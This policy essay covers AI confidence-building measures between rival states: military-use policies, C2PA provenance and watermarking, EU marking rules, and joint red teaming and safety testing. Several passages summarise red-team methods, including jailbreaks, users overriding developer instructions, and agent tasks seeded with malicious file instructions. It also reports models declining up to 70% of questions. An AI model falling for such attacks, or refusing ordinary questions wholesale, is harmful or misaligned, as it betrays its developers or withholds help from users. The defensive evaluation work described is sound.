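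Companies' rules on military use are harder to rely on. Sarah Shoker, the first author of the proceedings, led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and left the company in June 2025. At the end of February 2026, she wrote in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the leading companies had no coherent policies on military use. In her view, their public descriptions are deliberately vague and change often, which leaves executives free to decide later. When she joined OpenAI in 2021, it prohibited all military use. In 2024, it replaced the ban with wording that she found very vague.

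Shoker was writing during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI stated that its agreement allowed "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker questions the word "direct", since a model could be part of a weapon without directing it. OpenAI's models were already being used in a Pentagon trial of drone swarms to turn spoken commands into digital ones. A spokesperson had told Bloomberg that this use would have to comply with OpenAI's policy. Compliance depends on whether translating an order for a drone counts as helping to build a weapon.

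She reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was open to fully autonomous weapons for national defence in some cases but thought current systems were too unreliable. She considers this less restrictive than existing US policy, though she hopes she has misunderstood him. The comparison is doubtful, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous weapons either. Her broader worry, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that a company's limit based on reliability will shift as the models improve, and outsiders may not know what evidence led to the change.

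The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) similarly argues that companies' red lines matter only if contracts and technical safeguards enforce them, and otherwise serve mainly as signals. CBMs are also signals, but a foreign government can plan around a signal only if it is clear and lasts for a while, and by Shoker's account these policies are neither clear nor lasting.

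### How provenance records and watermarks work

Content provenance concerns a single piece of media. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and Sony. A C2PA record works roughly like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made the file, which can include the AI model and version.
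2. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and puts it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate links the key to a company or other organisation.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash again and checks the signature. If somebody has changed the file or the record, the check fails.
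5. A compatible program that edits the file adds another signed record, so that viewers can follow the history.

The signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the scene itself may have been faked. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that the standard is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. A camera could sign a genuine photograph of a screen displaying a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses this by checking that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject.

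IPTC's *C2PA FAQs* describe C2PA as a specification for metadata, the descriptive data that accompanies a file. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* warns that platforms can also strip metadata when users upload files. A file can therefore lose its C2PA record, so a missing record is weak evidence that the file is fake.

A watermark is part of the content. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two groups, and the model slightly favours one group as it writes. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. If ordinary writing would contain about 100 of them in a 200-word passage, the probability of finding at least 140 by chance is below one in ten million. Image watermarks work similarly, using faint patterns in the picture instead of word choices.

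Watermarks can be damaged or faked. Rewording can weaken the pattern in a text, and ordinary image compression can unintentionally destroy some marks. Shoker and colleagues also mention that someone could add a false watermark to authentic content. In a crisis, this could be more dangerous than removing a watermark, since it would let a government dismiss real footage of an attack as AI-generated.

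"Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" is too optimistic in suggesting that a watermark can show who was responsible for deploying a model. A watermark usually identifies, at most, the model or the company behind it, and millions of people may use the same model.

### The Zelenskyy video

The fake surrender video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, did little apparent damage in March 2022. It was crude, Ukrainian officials had warned about two weeks earlier that one might appear, and Zelenskyy quickly posted a denial. A better fake, released while the president was out of contact, would be harder to counter.

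Watermarks would help only if the forger used a tool that added them. Suppose there are 100 real clips and 100 fakes, and AI tools have detectably marked 80 of the fakes and none of the real clips. Then 20 of the 120 unmarked clips would be fake, so an unmarked clip would have about a 17% chance of being fake, compared with 50% before anyone checked for a mark.

If the clip comes from a hostile intelligence service that never marks its fakes, all 200 clips are unmarked and the chance that it is fake stays at 50%. An official who applied the 17% figure to this clip would trust it far too much. Widespread watermarking could even help a careful forger, because people would come to assume that unmarked clips are real.

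Signing the genuine videos works better. If the president's office signs 95 of its 100 real clips and the forger cannot copy the signature, 100 of the 105 unsigned clips are fake, so an unsigned surrender order would be about 95% likely to be fake. If the office signs only 10 of its clips, that figure falls to about 53%. The method therefore depends on the office signing nearly all its clips. It also depends on the signatures still being intact when somebody checks them.

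People in the news industry have been moving towards the same conclusion. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Kodera, 2026), a Japanese article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, reports that broadcasters once hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but that the practical task is now to sign authentic content.

### Adoption and the EU's marking duties

In February 2026 C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. Both developments show participation but are weak evidence of how many images carry a record. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) found in June 2025 that "basically no photos published online" carried one.

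Equipment has improved since then. Sony released the first C2PA camcorder in 2025 and has extended video signing to some of its other cameras, according to Kodera, though as of December 2026 its signing service for individual photographers covered only still images. Adobe's Premiere supports the standard, but the specialised editing programs that newsrooms use do not. Broadcasters would need compatible equipment at every step from the lens to the viewer's screen, and they are far from having it.

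Signing can also endanger the person behind the camera. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) cites an example from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker who gave her name to C2PA-enabled software later wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously. Somebody filming soldiers in an occupied town would have even more to fear. A president's office does not have this problem, so official statements are a sensible place to start signing.

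The European Union has made marking compulsory for much of the commercial market. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must label them visibly. The duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that providers that fail to add them now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

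A voluntary code sets out ways to comply and calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission's list includes the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's main model developers. The law still applies to companies that don't sign if they offer their systems in the EU. Common technical standards for marking and detection were still unfinished when the December deadline passed, according to Ifeng's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效* (2026), a Chinese news report.

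Efforts to require labels on AI-generated content predate the workshop. The European Commission first proposed disclosure rules for deepfakes in 2021. In November 2022, China issued rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, and broader requirements took effect there in September 2025. The AI Act excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require an intelligence service to mark a fake surrender video. Shoker and colleagues suggested that states could commit, even unilaterally, to using provenance tools and watermarks in their diplomatic and security work. A government could begin by signing its official videos.

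## Joint testing, crisis exercises and shared safety data

A government has little reason to believe a rival's system card if it cannot check the results. Shoker and colleagues therefore proposed that rivals also test models and rehearse crises together, and share some of the data developers use to make models safer.

In red teaming, testers examine what a model can do by trying to make it give dangerous advice or break its own rules. They need little background in machine learning, so a chemist or a diplomat can take part. Table-top exercises test how people and institutions respond to a crisis. Officials might play through a border clash in which a faked order to attack is circulating, and discover that neither side knows whom to call. Dataset sharing mainly concerns refusals, where a model declines a request because the answer could do harm. Two developers can put the same dangerous questions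 to their models and compare how often each one refuses. A small lab that can't afford many outside experts can reuse the questions.

The workshop's example of red teaming was a public evaluation planned for DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August 2023. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to take part. The Biden administration announced the event that May, and Shoker and colleagues say its similarity to their proposal is coincidental.

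For exercises between states, Shoker and colleagues point to Locked Shields, an annual exercise hosted by NATO's Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in which teams attack and defend computer networks. More than two thousand experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. The centre could add foundation models to the exercise, but Locked Shields is for allies and partners. UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament research institute, is a more plausible host for rivals, and Shoker and colleagues suggest that it hold an exercise linked to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Competitors could also start with "track 2" meetings, where academics and former officials talk without committing their governments. According to the proceedings, even a simulation can be hard to organise when trust is low.

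### Can rivals share safety without sharing performance?

Shoker and colleagues think a state can, for the most part, help make a rival's models safer without making them more capable, which would make all this cooperation easier. They see safety and performance as separate lines of research. A model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure, and developers can improve the first without much changing the second. States could therefore cooperate on safety and keep their performance research private, as companies already do when they publish safety tests but not their best training methods.

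This argument shows that performance can improve without safety, but rivals need to know that safety can improve without performance. Sometimes it can't, because some safety methods also make models more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide further training. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful.

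Tests can also reveal more than their designers intend. To find a model's most dangerous abilities, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, and other developers may want to copy their techniques. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability to measure progress.

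How much information leaks depends on what the parties share. A rival would learn very little about building a stronger model from a list of questions that a model should refuse. It could use the list to train a model to answer those questions, but it would still need the answers.

Shoker and colleagues name two other limits on shared refusal data, one of which is legal. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict what Americans may tell foreigners about items on the country's munitions list, which includes some technologies with civilian uses. Many labs avoid the problem by testing only with information that the rules don't control. A shared dataset would probably also leave out the controlled information, which is the area where governments most want reassurance.

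The other limit is that refusals cover only known dangers, so the dataset would have no question about a new toxic compound that a model devised. Shoker and colleagues recommended starting to share early, with public but hard-to-find information, because sharing could become riskier if models took on a larger role in biochemical discovery.

### Which topics are safest for rivals?

Bucknall and colleagues examined the problem more systematically, asking whether cooperation in each of four areas of technical AI safety would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They reached their ratings by arguing from historical cases and existing projects, and did not try to measure the benefits. Robert Trager, one of the 22 authors, had also co-written the proceedings.

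| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about a system | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
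| Evaluations: tests of capability and safety | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings complicate the workshop's proposals, because joint red teaming and shared tests are evaluations, one of the two riskier areas. Watermarking and a common definition of an AI incident belong to the safer areas. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals that test together choose subjects that involve few secrets, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would make cooperation easier but less valuable as a CBM, because a defence ministry has little to fear from bias in a rival's chatbot.

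In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics on which the two countries already hold similar views. They collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two researchers then separately judged whether the countries' views on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

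The overlap between the United States and China was strong on unreliable systems, telling users too little, bringing different groups together to discuss AI, and using AI to improve safety. It was moderate on evaluations, adversarial testing and dangerous capabilities. Both countries worried about chemical weapons, for example, but framed the problem differently. American documents focused on whether AI makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. A Chinese state-linked think tank grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content when it tested models.

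Because of this difference, a shared refusal dataset would have to be small. Both governments would want a model to refuse to help make nerve agents, but Chinese evaluations also test heavily for politically sensitive content, and an American company would be very unlikely to accept those questions as a safety standard.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the US and Chinese governments discuss testing for capabilities that affect national security, while standards bodies handle the reliability of commercial products. This is compatible with the recommendation of Bucknall and colleagues, who consider national security testing the riskier area. The two governments can agree that developers should test whether models help with nerve agents, and still keep their test questions from each other.

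The American half of the comparison is badly out of date because it relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of its 189 passages. Siddiqui and colleagues expected some continuity between administrations, such as on technical standards and limited talks with China. The resumption of the US–China dialogue in 2026 fits that expectation, though it offers little evidence about joint testing.

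### Tests between companies and allies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and invented more facts.

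Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But it found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a strict ranking. Human testers had developed some of the attacks against OpenAI's own models, and the company reused them word for word on Claude, so a model could do well because nobody had looked for its particular weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. The 70% figure is also a warning for refusal datasets, because a useless model that declined every question would get a perfect score on refusals.

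Both companies are American, so the exercise involved commercial competitors but not rival states. Employees of both companies co-wrote the proceedings, but that doesn't show that the workshop led to the test. The method might still work across borders, since neither company had to hand over a model's weights or explain how it trained the model. But OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards so that the tests could run, and a company might hesitate to do the same for a competitor in a rival country.

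Governments have tested models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links AI safety institutes and similar offices. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint test, which examined AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. The United States and China did not take part, although Mandarin was one of the test languages.

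Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In Singapore's part, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction, or ordinary errands that it could easily handle unsafely. Human reviewers passed the stronger agent on about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on about 14% to 35%.

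The institutes also had two other models judge the same behaviour. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case, the judge models classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human reviewers also had trouble, debating, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

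If friendly institutes have to argue about what counts as a pass, two governments that distrust each other could easily read the same result in opposite ways. They would need to agree on how to score a test before running it. Seah and colleagues treat such problems of method as the main subject of the exercise and caution against reading much into the scores. They ran each combination of model and language only once, and a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

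The scoring also doesn't clearly separate safety from performance. An agent could fail the ordinary errands because it didn't know how to use the tools, and agents failed harmless tasks about 30% of the time in English. A more capable agent could therefore earn a better safety score without becoming more cautious.

### Chinese participants in Singapore

Chinese experts have taken part in red teaming organised by Singapore. In November 2024, 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Japan and Vietnam, met to test language models for harmful stereotypes, according to *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) by IMDA, the Singaporean government's media and communications authority. They found more than 1,000 prompts that elicited such stereotypes, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the challenge as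 one of the largest public red-teaming exercises run by third parties up to that time.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists the developers of the four models as Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore. Chinese experts therefore helped test American models, but the challenge included no Chinese model.

A second challenge, in 2026, tested applications for data leaks. It drew participants from 14 countries and found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) names Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, as a partner.

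Of these tests, Singapore's come closest to what the workshop wanted, because they included China and several countries with which it has serious disputes. But the participants were cultural experts and research institutes, not defence officials, and the subjects were stereotypes and leaks. This is roughly what one would expect from Bucknall and colleagues' analysis, which implies that rivals can test together when the subject involves few secrets.

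None of these tests rehearsed a crisis. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recommend that countries run war games about a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which could follow if AI systems took over most AI research. They cite other work for that idea and cite the proceedings once, for CBMs "such as incident sharing". None of the 22 authors, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on the proceedings, so the citation shows that the proceedings have readers beyond their contributors. It isn't evidence that any government or company has adopted a measure because of them.

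### What would a reluctant state gain?

The workshop's participants considered offering states incentives to cooperate. A state that accepted monitoring and verification would first get access to infrastructure for testing AI systems. Later it would get data, along with subsidies to help young companies with their own testing. To run the scheme, the participants suggested either new offices inside existing agencies, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or an international institution that would check compliance and distribute the benefits.

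Two of the working groups independently compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Shoker and colleagues call the idea of an "IAEA for AI" potentially problematic but don't explain why. One likely reason is that IAEA inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy a dataset and leave the original intact. A supplier can also stop sending reactor fuel to a country that breaks the rules, but a state that left the AI scheme would keep the data it had already received.

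The Non-Proliferation Treaty also places the lightest inspection requirements on the strongest states. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency built on the same terms would have the least access to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI.

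Access to testing infrastructure might appeal to a country with a small AI industry, though the participants expected some weaker states to suspect that CBMs would leave them at a disadvantage. Shared data would do little to attract the United States or China, which already have plenty. Advanced computing power would probably interest China more, since American export controls restrict its supply of chips, but the United States is unlikely to offer it. Bucknall and colleagues rate shared infrastructure as risky partly because computers meant for safety research can also run harmful projects.

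Self-interest may encourage sharing better than payment does. Bucknall and colleagues cite the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorised Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A set of questions that test whether models refuse dangerous requests might also be safe to share if drawn from public information. Sharing it might also serve American interests, since an American city is safer if Chinese models also refuse to help a terrorist make nerve agent.
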